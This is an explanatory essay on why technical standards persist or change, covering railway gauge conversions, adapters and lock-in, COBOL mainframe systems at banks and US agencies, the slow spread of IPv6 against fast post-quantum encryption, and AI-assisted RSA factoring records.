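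Railways gained most on the shorter routes. On the shortest quarter of routes, their share of the freight rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter, it went from 23% to 19%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the shortest route, about 500 miles, Gross estimates that rail traffic rose by 50% and steamship traffic fell by 30%. The effect faded out at around 700 to 750 miles.

Total traffic grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. Gross found freight rate records for 36 of the routes, and the only changes between March 1886 and July 1887 were small increases on two of them. Shippers got faster service, but the railways kept their cost savings. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville and Nashville had risen about 17 percentage points more than the wider market's movement implied.

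Steamships are an imperfect comparison because they lost some of the traffic that railways gained, which exaggerates the gap between them. Gross therefore repeated the analysis with market shares and got similar results. The finding on total traffic is less certain, because four years may have been too short for new trade to develop and comparing short and long routes would miss any growth that was equal on both.

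### Australia and Spain

Fourteen major railways in the South took part in the joint decision of 1885. Australia had fewer owners to bring together, with five mainland states and a federal government, yet Gigacz's *Inches Apart* describes how passengers between Melbourne and Sydney had to change trains at Albury, on the state border.

In 1921 an Australian royal commission rejected third rails and mechanical devices and recommended converting all railways to 4 feet 8.5 inches, the gauge New South Wales already used. The state premiers and the prime minister adopted that gauge in November. The first stage included a standard-gauge line across the continent and the conversion of all the broad-gauge track in Victoria and South Australia. This stage would have cost £21.6 million over about eight years, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics (1922).

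The states instead converted a few main routes over many decades. Sydney had a standard-gauge link to Brisbane in 1930, to Melbourne in 1962 and to Adelaide in 1983, according to the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. The direct line between Melbourne and Adelaide followed in 1995, which removed the break of gauge on the country's east-west corridor, according to BITRE's government research report *Optimising Harmonisation in the Australian Railway Industry*.

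Deciding who would pay was harder in Australia. The commission's engineers proposed splitting the cost evenly, according to Sarlines Railway Books' *The Break of Gauge* (2026). An even split would have ignored how much each state stood to gain and charged New South Wales for altering its neighbours' track. In the American South, each company paid for its own line and expected to recover the money from its own freight, and the companies already had an agreement on sharing traffic.

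Private companies could also bargain in ways that governments could not. In the 1860s, two American railways paid much of the cost of a third rail across Ontario because it connected their lines. In 1871, the Pennsylvania Railroad leased several routes in New Jersey for 999 years and soon changed their gauge. One state can't as easily take over another's railway. Puffert calls the Australian case an "institutional failure".

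Spain's broad gauge caused little trouble until trade with the rest of Europe grew, and by then there was a great deal of track to change. In 2001, Puffert reported an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion. Coordination within the country is not the main obstacle, because the national network has had essentially one owner for decades. Spain built its high-speed lines to the standard gauge and began replacing worn sleepers on older lines with ones that fit both gauges. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden, which had also chosen broad gauges, converted in the 1850s while their networks were still small.

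### When adapters help and when they hold up a switch

In a 1988 study of electricity supply, Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn called adapters "gateway technologies". Their main example was the rotary converter, patented in 1887, which turned direct current into alternating current and back. According to Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, they found that the machine worked equally well in both directions but helped alternating current to win. Alternating current was easier to send over long distances. With a converter, a city company could buy power from a distant station and keep its direct-current equipment until it wore out.

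The Erie Railroad's third rail had a similar effect. After the company finished laying it along its main line in New York state in 1878, more than 20 connecting companies could convert their 1,500 miles of branches whenever it suited them.

Adapters can also prevent a switch that would have been worthwhile. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, showed that a market can end up less compatible with adapters than without them. They also found that a firm controlling one of the technologies may want to make conversion expensive.

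A small example shows how an adapter can do harm. Suppose 60 users have a new standard and 40 have an old one. Each user gains 0.1 from every partner they can work with, and switching standards costs 1.5. An adapter costs 0.5 and works in both directions, but it may preserve only part of the gain from partners who use the other standard. The table shows the payoff to one of the 40 users with the old standard.

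| | Keeps the old standard | Switches alone | All 40 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 3.9 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Adapter preserving 70% of the gain | 7.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Adapter preserving all of the gain | 9.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Without an adapter, each user of the old standard does better by switching, so the old standard disappears. With the 70% adapter, nobody gains by switching alone, so all 40 stay and get 7.6 each, instead of the 8.4 they would get without the adapter. The 60 users of the new standard also lose, getting 8.7 each instead of 9.9. In this example, the old users stay and end up worse off with any adapter that preserves between about 52% and 83% of the gain. With a perfect adapter they also stay, but they are better off than if they had switched.

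The Grand Trunk's adjustable wheels might have removed the pressure for a common gauge if they had worked, since the company converted only after they failed. In the South, bogie exchange was too slow and expensive to remove that pressure, and its cost rose as freight traffic grew.

Choi (1995), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, found that because two-way adapters benefit both sides, each group may wait for the other to buy them. If the old standard has enough users, newcomers end up paying, even after they outnumber the old users. If the old users pay, they do it too late, and in Choi's basic model they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone.

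Cheap software adapters could keep AI agents stuck on an old standard, much as the 70% adapter does to the old users in the example. The companies that run the agents could still agree to switch together and share the costs, but the Southern railways did so through a price-fixing cartel, and US law prohibited such agreements in 1890.

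## COBOL and mainframes after sixty years

Many large banks and government agencies still depend on programs that people began writing in the 1960s and 1970s, although they could replace them without anyone else's agreement. A railway that changed its gauge alone lost its connections to its neighbours, but a bank can replace the software behind its accounts and stay connected to other banks as long as its interface with them stays the same. The survival of these old programs therefore shows how much the costs of rebuilding and verifying software can lock in by themselves.

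COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, is a programming language for keeping business records. A committee of computer makers and US government users designed it in 1959, and its instructions, such as "ADD DEPOSIT TO BALANCE", read like English. A mainframe is a large central computer built to process huge numbers of transactions almost without interruption. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses mainframes for its main tax records. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* puts the availability of the agency's central computing at between 99.99% and 99.999%, which allows 5 to 53 minutes of downtime a year.

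### From the cash machine to the overnight run

Suppose a customer asks a cash machine for $100. The machine sends a message with the card number, the amount and the encrypted PIN to the customer's bank, through a card network if the machine belongs to someone else. On the bank's mainframe, the message starts a short program, often written in COBOL. The program finds the account, checks the balance and the daily limit, sets aside $100 and sends back an approval. The machine then pays out.

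The bank usually completes its records later, in a batch run that processes the day's transactions together. In the classic design, one program sorts the transactions by account number. Another reads them alongside a master file, which lists every account in the same order, and writes a new master file with the updated balances. Further programs add interest and fees, prepare statements and send totals to the bank's general accounts. Each program needs the output of an earlier one, so a fault early in the night can delay all the later programs. Boing Boing (2020) describes big banks' mainframes running COBOL every night to balance the day's books.

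Banks added mobile apps to their COBOL systems without replacing them. According to a post on DEV Community, a request from a banking app goes first to modern software and then through several connecting layers to the COBOL program that moves the money. These adapter layers give customers a modern service, which removes much of the pressure to replace the COBOL programs.

### What makes the code hard to leave

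Old systems are hard to rewrite largely because the code is the only complete record of what they do. A bank's programs contain decades of decisions about fees, leap years, closed branches and changes in the law, and the people who made them have often retired. Someone who converts old database programs for a living reports never having seen a programmer's guide for one (Polizeros, 2017). Some banks still call retired programmers in their seventies for help with code they wrote in the 1980s. A team that rewrites such a system must work out which oddities are mistakes and which ones somebody relies on.

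Arithmetic also causes trouble, because most programming languages store fractions in binary by default. Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. COBOL has built-in fixed-point decimal arithmetic, which stores amounts as exact decimal digits. IBM, the main manufacturer of mainframes, cites this as one reason financial institutions adopted the language.

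Cobsolete, a blog by a critic of COBOL, replies that any modern language can do the same calculations. That is true. Java, for example, has a standard decimal library. But a replacement must also round exactly as the old program did. Suppose a bank pays 0.01% interest a day in whole cents. An account with $1,257 earns 12.57 cents. COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer tells it to round, so the customer gets 12 cents, while a new program that rounds to the nearest cent pays 13 cents. If the bank has 10 million accounts, about half would differ by a cent, for a total of $50,000 a day.

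A typical COBOL file has no labels for its fields. The first ten characters of each record might be the account number and the next thirty the customer's name, but only the programs that use the file contain this layout. If a programmer makes the name five characters longer, every later field moves, and any program with the old layout reads the wrong data. Amounts often have no decimal point. A file might hold the digits 12345, and the program's definition determines whether they mean 123.45 or 12.345.

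Moving a program off a mainframe can change the order in which it sorts records. IBM mainframes normally sort letters before digits, and most other computers do the opposite. If account numbers contain both and a team moves only one of the overnight programs to another kind of computer, that program may no longer match transactions to accounts.

Large institutions have many programs that depend on each other in these ways. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* reports that the bank BNY Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs. Changing a shared file means changing every program that reads it, often across several departments. A bank therefore faces its own coordination problem, although its management can order everyone to switch.

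### Where the COBOL statistics come from

Articles often say that 220 billion or 800 billion lines of COBOL are in use, and that the language handles 95% of cash-machine transactions. The 800 billion figure comes from a survey paid for by a company that sells COBOL tools. Nobody seems able to trace the other two figures to an original source.

The figure of 220 billion lines of COBOL is older than the 2017 Reuters report that many writers credit for it. Coding Horror's *COBOL* quoted it in 2009, for the language's fiftieth anniversary, and Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher* attributes it to the research company Gartner in the 1990s.

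According to Cobsolete, the count of COBOL lines began with a 1995 Gartner estimate that it would cost $300 billion, at $1 a line, to stop the world's software from failing in the year 2000. Others turned this into 300 billion lines of code in all languages and assumed that 50% to 60% of it was COBOL, and later writers raised the result. A commenter on Slashdot instead traces the count to a 1997 survey of 421 companies by DataPro, a firm that Gartner bought that year. Both accounts are partly guesswork, and they agree only that the number dates from the 1990s, so it can't show how much COBOL is in use today.

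The research company Vanson Bourne produced the 800 billion figure for Micro Focus, which sells software for COBOL programmers. According to Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022), Micro Focus wanted to replace an estimate based on mid-1990s data and saw an opportunity to "own" the subject. The survey asked 1,104 people how much COBOL their organisations had in production.

*How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) outlines how the researchers turned these answers into a world total. They adjusted each answer for the respondent's confidence in it, then weighted the results with Micro Focus's own estimates of the market for each type of computer. This gave a range of 775 to 850 billion lines. Only 40% of respondents were very confident in their answers, but the weighting matters more than their confidence because it scales a thousand answers up to the whole world, and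 outsiders can't check the market estimates behind it. The Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, separately estimated 250 billion lines.

A rough calculation suggests that 800 billion lines is too high. The survey placed about 83% of the code, or 664 billion lines, on IBM's primary mainframe system. Cobsolete puts the number of mainframes remaining worldwide at about 10,000, without giving a source. If so, the average mainframe would hold about 66 million lines, more than the roughly 60 million that the US Social Security Administration, one of the largest users of COBOL, had in total. The 800 billion figure could still be right if there are several times as many mainframes as Cobsolete reports.

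The 95% figure has the weakest basis. Reuters published it in 2017 and IBM repeats it, while Increment attributes it to companies that maintain COBOL systems. Cobsolete traces it to the 1997 DataPro survey, which covered only mainframe users, and guesses that the figure meant 19 out of 20 banks. If so, the survey found only that nearly all banks with mainframes used them for card transactions, which is to be expected. Cobsolete's own ceiling of 40% is no better, because it divides 10,000 mainframes by 25,000 banks and so assumes that every bank handles the same number of transactions.

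Copying has also introduced errors. Writers who cite Reuters say COBOL handles $3 trillion of commerce a day, while IBM's page lists $3 billion, and both figures still circulate.

### The US government's oldest systems

Audits of particular systems are better evidence, because auditors have checked that the systems exist and are in use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three old systems each most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, including age, security and running costs. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 with the highest scores.

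| Department or agency | Age of system in years | Outdated programming language | Planned completion of modernisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Milestones incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Milestones incomplete |
| Treasury | 51 | Yes | Milestones incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | 2031 |
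| Transportation | 31 | Yes | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Milestones incomplete |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | August 2027 |

GAO withheld the names of the 11 systems to avoid helping attackers. Seven of them had known security weaknesses. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining what it already has.

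In *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, the National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group, reports some costs from the full audit. It identifies the 59-year-old Treasury system as the Business Master File, which holds businesses' tax records and costs $332 million a year to operate. In 2024 the IRS estimated that modernising it would cost $549 million, while an independent assessment put the figure at $1.25 billion, more than twice as much. If a new system cut running costs by a third, it would pay for itself in about five years at the lower estimate and about 11 at the higher one. The case for replacement therefore depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the real cost.

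GAO made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and agencies had finished modernising only three of them by February 2025. GAO's Kevin Walsh attributes such delays to shortages of money and expertise, and to the size of systems that agencies cannot simply switch off (*Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?*, 2025). In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make agencies list all their old systems and plan what to do with them, according to the consultancy CGI (2026).

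### The Individual Master File

The Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s, holds the tax account of every individual American taxpayer. Its core programs are in assembly language, which is harder than COBOL to move to other machines because its instructions are specific to one type of processor. The file was originally stored on magnetic tapes, which the IRS flew between its processing centres to keep their records consistent, according to Federal News Network.

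The IRS has been trying to replace this technology for more than thirty years. Tax Systems Modernization, a programme launched around 1990, cost billions of dollars. The next attempt, the Customer Account Data Engine, ended in 2009 without replacing the Individual Master File. Its successor, CADE 2, started the same year.

The IRS first expected to spend about $377 million on developing CADE 2 and to retire the old file by 2014. GAO's *Information Technology* (2021) found that it had spent $1.47 billion by September 2020, nearly four times as much, and had moved the date for a reduced version of the work to 2023. The programme had built a modern database of taxpayers' records, and the IRS now processed returns on the old file daily instead of weekly, which sped up refunds. But the IRS had changed the programme's cost, schedule or scope seven times between 2016 and 2019. It had also dropped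 the aim of retiring the old file in this phase and set a new target of 2030 for doing so.

In April 2016 the IRS began rewriting the file's two most complex programs in Java. They post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and work out what each person owes. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined the testing in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024).

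The new programs had to produce the same outputs as the old ones, so testers ran both on the same data and compared the results. They sorted the mismatches into errors in the new Java code, faults in the old file, and differences they could safely accept. Accepted differences needed further tests to make sure they did not harm any system that used the results. The new programs also had to finish within three hours. They took 4.6 hours at first and met the limit only after engineers doubled the programs' share of the mainframe.

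The IRS then planned to run both versions side by side on live work for eight months. It originally required 38 processing cycles without a defect before this parallel run could begin. When it became clear that the new programs would miss that target, managers let the run start in April 2024 while the team was still fixing defects. The run would end in December, so it would not include the busiest part of the tax season. The IRS also had to keep the old programs ready in case the new ones failed.

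The IRS put off the switch until after the 2025 tax season, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The new programs went into production in mid-2025, nine years after the project began. They replaced two programs, and the IRS is still converting others from assembly language to Java. In May 2026, the IRS (2026) described the Individual Master File as a set of batch programs that run every night on an IBM mainframe. They exchange data with more than two dozen other systems, including some at the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration.

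Verification was probably the largest cost of the rewrite, although the IRS has not published a breakdown. The audit mostly covers mismatches, trial runs and fallback plans, with very little about writing Java. Testing was not the only problem, as GAO also blamed budget cuts, a shortage of skilled staff and a scope that was too broad. In 2025 the IRS paused its modernisation work again and cut its main technology initiatives from 23 to nine, according to FedScoop's *After timeout on modernization, IRS eyes new IT plans*.

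### New machines for old programs

An agency can run a 60-year-old program on a new, faster computer because IBM has kept its mainframes compatible with the System/360, which it announced in 1964. IBM has replaced the implementation many times but kept the interface on which its customers' programs rely. Staying with IBM mainframes has therefore cost customers much less than if each new machine had required them to rewrite their programs.

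Customers are still buying mainframes. IBM's mainframe revenue rose 61% in the third quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, to its highest level for a third quarter in nearly two decades, according to CRN Asia's *IBM*. In the first quarter of 2026, IBM (2026) reported double-digit growth for its infrastructure business, which includes mainframes.

The rise in IBM's mainframe sales is good evidence that large customers don't plan to leave mainframes soon, but weaker evidence that mainframes are gaining ground. IBM had just released a new model, the z17, and sales always jump when it does. Existing customers may account for the whole increase, and some of them bought the machines for new work, such as running AI models to detect fraud. Investors have been less confident about the future of mainframes, and IBM's shares fell on news that AI could translate COBOL.

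### Two banks that replaced their systems

TSB is a British bank that separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2013. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015, but TSB continued to rent its computer systems from Lloyds. Sabadell's technology company built a new platform, and Lloyds contributed £450 million towards the move. TSB had planned to switch in November 2017 but postponed, and moved most of its customers over a single weekend in April 2018.

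TSB's customer data arrived intact, but the new platform started failing at once. Britain's two financial regulators found that the problems affected all of the bank's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and that the bank did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and the bank also paid £32.7 million in compensation. About 80,000 customers left, and TSB put the total cost of the failure in 2018 at £330 million.

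The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board hired to investigate, concluded in 2019 that neither the new platform nor the company running it was ready. TSB had tested how well the platform coped with heavy use at only one of its two data centres, which saved time before the move but contributed to the problems afterwards. A commentator interviewed by the German broadcaster DW suggested that the cause might be old code that nobody alive could understand, but the official findings point to other causes.

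Commonwealth Bank of Australia did better. In 2008 it began replacing its main banking system with software from the German company SAP, and budgeted A$580 million over four years. The work took five years and cost more than A$1 billion, according to Reuters. The bank moved its products in stages, starting with term deposits, which have few transactions. At each stage it tested the new system on real accounts before moving more of them. The new system updated customers' balances immediately instead of overnight.

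The bank has not published how much of the cost went on rebuilding and how much on verification. It bought the core software ready-made, so adapting it, moving the accounts and checking the results must have taken much of the money. Neither bank had to persuade other banks to change. Coordination with outsiders was a small part of the cost for both, even though each had to keep its connections to the payment networks.

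These cases also show why a bank's managers might prefer to wait. Commonwealth Bank's project succeeded but still cost nearly twice its budget. A manager who approves such a project takes the blame if it fails, while most of the benefit comes years later.

### The plan for Social Security

The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and other benefits to more than 65 million people. In March 2025, Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to move the agency's systems off COBOL within months. In 2017, the agency had expected to take about five years to modernise its core systems, but it turned to other work during the pandemic.

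The agency was still running COBOL at the end of 2025. Nobody had carried out the plan, so this is little evidence about whether AI can translate 60 million lines of code in a few months. The main risk was that a faulty translation might underpay or miss some beneficiaries, and that nobody would notice until they complained. To rule this out, the agency would have to compare the old and new systems over many monthly payments, including rare cases such as a widow who remarries or a worker with two pensions. Faster programming would not shorten a trial that has to run through a full year of payments, although testers can replay old records much more quickly.

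### Old systems as a selected sample

The systems in this section are unusual, because people have replaced or abandoned most software ever written. If organisations replaced a random 10% of their programs every year, 0.9⁶⁰ of the original programs, or about 0.18%, would remain after 60 years. Out of a million programs from the 1960s, some 1,800 would still be running. Journalists could write many articles about these programs even though turnover had been rapid throughout.

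Agencies modernised three of the ten systems that GAO's auditors listed in 2019 for being old and troublesome in a little under six years. If they kept up that pace, half of such systems would be gone after about 11 years. Ten systems are far too few for a reliable forecast, but even systems like these do not last for ever. The IRS has also discarded much of the software it developed to replace the Individual Master File, which is still in use.

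Surveys of COBOL users have the same bias. Cobsolete points out that companies unhappy with their mainframes got rid of them and dropped out of DataPro's surveys. The remaining users were more satisfied on average, even if nobody had changed their mind. Likewise, 92% of respondents in the Micro Focus survey called their COBOL applications strategic, but the survey did not include companies that had already moved everything to another language.

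Organisations tend to replace the programs that are easy to test and have few others depending on them, so real survivors are not a random 0.2%, either. Those that remain are mostly programs whose failure would be expensive and whose behaviour nobody has fully written down. AI agents that make rewriting cheap would probably strengthen this pattern at first by replacing the simple systems. Whether they also replace systems like the Individual Master File depends on how much they can reduce the cost of verification.

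## Internet addresses and internet encryption

Two of the internet's basic standards are changing at very different speeds. Nobody can order the whole internet to switch, the way a bank's managers can order every department to. Engineers published IPv6, a replacement for the internet's address system, in 1998. In the third quarter of 2026 it still carried less than 30% of the web requests reaching Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for millions of websites. In October 2022 Cloudflare switched on a form of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and 73% of the connections people make to its network now use it.

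### Two sizes of address

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each carrying the numerical addresses of its sender and its destination. IPv4, in use since 1983, gives each address 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, roughly one for every two people alive. IPv6 addresses have 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

An IPv4 packet has exactly 32 bits for each address, which is too few to hold an IPv6 address. A phone with only an IPv6 address therefore can't exchange packets directly with a website that has only an IPv4 address.

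Most networks that adopt IPv6 run it alongside IPv4, an arrangement called dual stack. Every connection keeps working, but the network must maintain two systems and still needs a scarce IPv4 address for each machine. A network can instead give its users only IPv6 addresses and install a translator, which rewrites packets travelling to and from IPv4 websites. The network that has switched to IPv6 usually pays for the translator, much as newcomers pay for adapters in Choi's model.

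### Making the old addresses last

The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, yet the internet kept growing, largely because many devices can share one address. When a laptop and a phone in the same home open the same website, the home router replaces each device's private address with its own public one and labels the two connections with different port numbers, say 50001 for the laptop and 50002 for the phone. When a reply arrives, the router looks up the port number in a table and forwards the reply to the right device. There are 65,536 port numbers, so an internet provider can use the same method to put many households behind one address.

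Address sharing makes it hard for a computer outside the home to start a connection to one inside, which complicates video calls, online games and home servers. Software makers have found ways round this, and most people never notice the problem. ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* (2026) attributes the slow uptake of IPv6 to address sharing and to the protocol's lack of compelling new features.

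Organisations that received large blocks of addresses in the early years can also sell them. IPv4 addresses have traded for $50 each, and some owners have used blocks as collateral for loans, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services*. At that price, a company can buy 1,000 more addresses for about $50,000 without waiting for anyone else to switch to IPv6. Since 2024 Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address.

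Tom's Hardware suggests that Amazon's charge for IPv4 addresses prompted some engineers to add IPv6. But a customer avoids the $44 charge only by giving up the IPv4 address. A public website can't do that while some of its visitors have no IPv6, unless it pays a delivery network to receive them, and then the delivery network needs IPv4 addresses.

### IPv6 after 28 years

Google measures the share of its users who reach it over IPv6. The share was still below 1% in June 2012, when several large websites and internet providers switched IPv6 on permanently. It first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.1%, up from 46.33% a year earlier. That day was a Saturday, when more people browse from home and mobile networks, which are more likely than offices to have IPv6. At the past year's pace, the share would take more than ten years to reach 90%.

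Other measurements are lower.

| Measurement in 2026 | IPv6 share |
|---|---|
| Google users, 28 March | 50.1% |
| APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, spring | 43.13% |
| Cloudflare, spring | 40.1% |
| Cloudflare, all web requests including bots, July to September | 29.54% |
| Traffic at the Seattle internet exchange, April | About 10% |

The network engineer Randy Bush, who contributed the Seattle figure, objected in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026) that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube. One internet exchange isn't representative either, but Google's users are clearly ahead of the internet as a whole in adopting IPv6.

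IPv6's share of all requests counted by Cloudflare fell slightly over the year, from 31.25% to 29.54%, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Over the same period, bots grew from 30.13% to 35.49% of requests. If bots used only IPv4, the IPv6 share among people would have risen from 44.7% to 45.8%, so the growth in bot traffic could account for the entire fall. Some bots do use IPv6, and the published IPv6 figures don't separate bots from people. Still, there is no sign that software clients, which include AI companies' crawlers, are moving the internet towards IPv6.

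IPv6 use varies widely by country. In India, more than two thirds of requests to sites that offered both IPv4 and IPv6 used IPv6 in 2025, compared with less than a third worldwide, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. The mobile operator Jio launched there in 2016, after IPv4 addresses had become scarce. It had no old network to convert, used IPv6 from the start, and soon had hundreds of millions of customers.

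### How a browser and a server agree on a key

Before a browser and a web server can encrypt anything, they need to share a secret number. They create one by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper can read. In a toy version, both sides start from the numbers 3 and 17. The browser picks a secret, 6, and sends the remainder when 3⁶ is divided by 17, which is 15. The server picks 7 and sends the remainder for 3⁷, which is 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power 6, the server raises 15 to the power 7, and each divides the result by 17. Both get a remainder of 8, which becomes their shared secret.

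An eavesdropper who sees 15 and 11 would have to work backwards to find the 6 or the 7. This is easy with small numbers but infeasible for ordinary computers with very large ones. Most websites use a related method called X25519, which replaces these powers with arithmetic on an elliptic curve. A large enough quantum computer could work backwards with either method. Nobody has built one, but someone could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later if such a computer is built.

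The browser starts the exchange by sending a list of the key agreement methods it supports, along with its half of the calculation for one or more of them. The server skips any methods it doesn't recognise, chooses one it knows, and replies with its own half of the calculation. A browser maker can therefore add a method without asking any website to change.

Browsers have added a hybrid method that combines X25519 with ML-KEM, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024. The browser sends the server a public key for each. The X25519 exchange gives both sides one shared secret, and the server uses the ML-KEM key to encrypt a second secret and sends it back. Both sides then derive the encryption key from the two secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods. If ML-KEM turned out to have a flaw, X25519 would still protect the connection, so browser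 makers could adopt a fairly new method without first being certain that it was safe.

The hybrid increased the browser's half of the key exchange from 32 bytes to 1,216, so the browser's first message often no longer fitted in one packet, and some old servers and firewalls rejected it. Their owners had to fix them, but most of the web kept working.

Cloudflare enabled the new method by default in October 2022, but it could make little difference until browsers supported it. Google turned it on in desktop Chrome in 2024, and Apple did the same on iPhones in September 2025. For most people, the only change was an automatic browser update. By November 2025 the method protected 52% of Cloudflare's traffic that used the current version of web encryption, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website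 identity is next* (2026) reports that the share of human connections it protected reached 73% by December 2026.

### Certificates and old devices

Those connections still use older cryptography to prove a website's identity. A server proves who it is with a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches for the server's public key with a digital signature. NIST has standardised a quantum-resistant signature method, ML-DSA, but even its smallest signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A browser checks several signatures for each new connection, so larger signatures would slow the first exchange with every site.

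Engineers are developing a smaller certificate that contains a short proof that it appears in a public log. The browser can then download the log's large signatures once and reuse them. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027, but it needs Google's approval before Chrome will trust them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cloudflare finds certificates harder to replace than key agreement because they depend on long-lived keys and other companies' systems.

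Backward compatibility makes new certificates easy to introduce, because browsers can accept them alongside the old ones. But if an attacker can forge the old signatures, a browser that still accepts them can be fooled even by a fake copy of a website that has upgraded. The protection is complete only when browsers reject the old certificates, which is hard to do because it would cut off every website still using them.

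Connections between servers have also been slow to adopt newer encryption. When a browser requests a page through Cloudflare, Cloudflare often has to fetch it from the website owner's server over a separate connection, which may use older encryption. Embedded devices such as electricity meters, cars and factory controllers can be even harder to upgrade. Many stay in service for a decade or more and rarely receive updates, and some have a key for checking software permanently written into a chip, so replacing the cryptography means replacing the device.

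AI can help with part of this work. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes an internal tool that searches the company's code for cryptography and the programs that depend on it. Such a tool makes old systems easier to find and rebuild, but it doesn't help with a meter that can't be updated.

### Why encryption changed faster

In the third quarter of 2025, IPv6 and quantum-resistant key agreement had almost the same share of Cloudflare's requests.

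| | IPv6 | Quantum-resistant key agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests, July to September 2025 | 31.25% | 32.04% |
| Share of requests, July to September 2026 | 29.54% | 57.30% |
| How an early mover reaches everyone else | Keeps an IPv4 address or uses a translator | Falls back to the old method |
| Who must act for one connection to change | The device, the website and the networks between them | The browser maker and the server's operator |
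| Penalty for staying | The price of IPv4 addresses | Recorded traffic may become readable |

Backward compatibility helped encryption more than it helped IPv6. A browser with the hybrid method can still connect to old servers, and it gets the full benefit from each upgraded server immediately. A dual-stack network can also reach everyone, but its owner can't drop IPv4 until nearly everyone else has moved to IPv6. The first browser to add hybrid encryption lost very little and began to benefit as soon as one server supported it, whereas the first agent to switch in the earlier example of 1,000 agents took a loss.

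Changing key agreement also required fewer parties to act than adopting IPv6. Key agreement messages travel inside packets as ordinary data, so most of the networks between a browser and a server don't have to do anything. A few browser makers and delivery networks could change a large share of web traffic, just as a small group of railways could change the gauge of the South. IPv6 needs support from each network on the route, and thousands of companies run the internet's networks.

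The penalties for not switching also fall on different people at different times. Anyone whose medical records or business plans must stay secret for ten years has a reason to change encryption before quantum computers can break the current kind. A company that stays on IPv4 pays a known price for the addresses it needs, or nothing if it already owns enough.

Compatibility alone would not have been enough. HTTP/3, a newer protocol for carrying web pages, can also be added one server at a time while old browsers use the previous version, but its share of Cloudflare's requests fell from 22.98% to 20.17% over the same year. Certificates have also barely changed, even though the same browser makers and delivery networks are involved. An attacker can't use recorded traffic to impersonate a website retroactively, so there was less reason to hurry. These cases are too few to show exactly how much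 each factor contributed, but the fast change had compatibility, the involvement of these companies and a reason to hurry in its favour.

### Breaking a standard with AI

An AI model can end a standard by finding a way to break it, without having to design a better one. The standard then becomes dangerous to use, even if everyone else still uses it.

RSA, a method used for many certificates, relies on factoring being hard. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but recovering the two primes from the product is much harder, and practically impossible when the primes have hundreds of digits. Researchers measure progress by factoring numbers from a published list of challenges. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when people working with AI agents broke it twice in 16 days.

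*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September and Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Their agents adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and ran it on idle machines. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously for the ten days.

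The records came from better engineering, not from a new mathematical weakness in RSA. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the subject, estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than Weis's 896-bit number. Since that number took 30 GPU-years, a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

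Keys of 1,024 bits are much more vulnerable. Factoring one would take roughly 900 GPU-years, about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, according to the standard running-time formula for the best known factoring method. An organisation with 10,000 GPUs could do that in about a month. Public websites stopped using such keys more than a decade ago, but some old equipment still depends on them.

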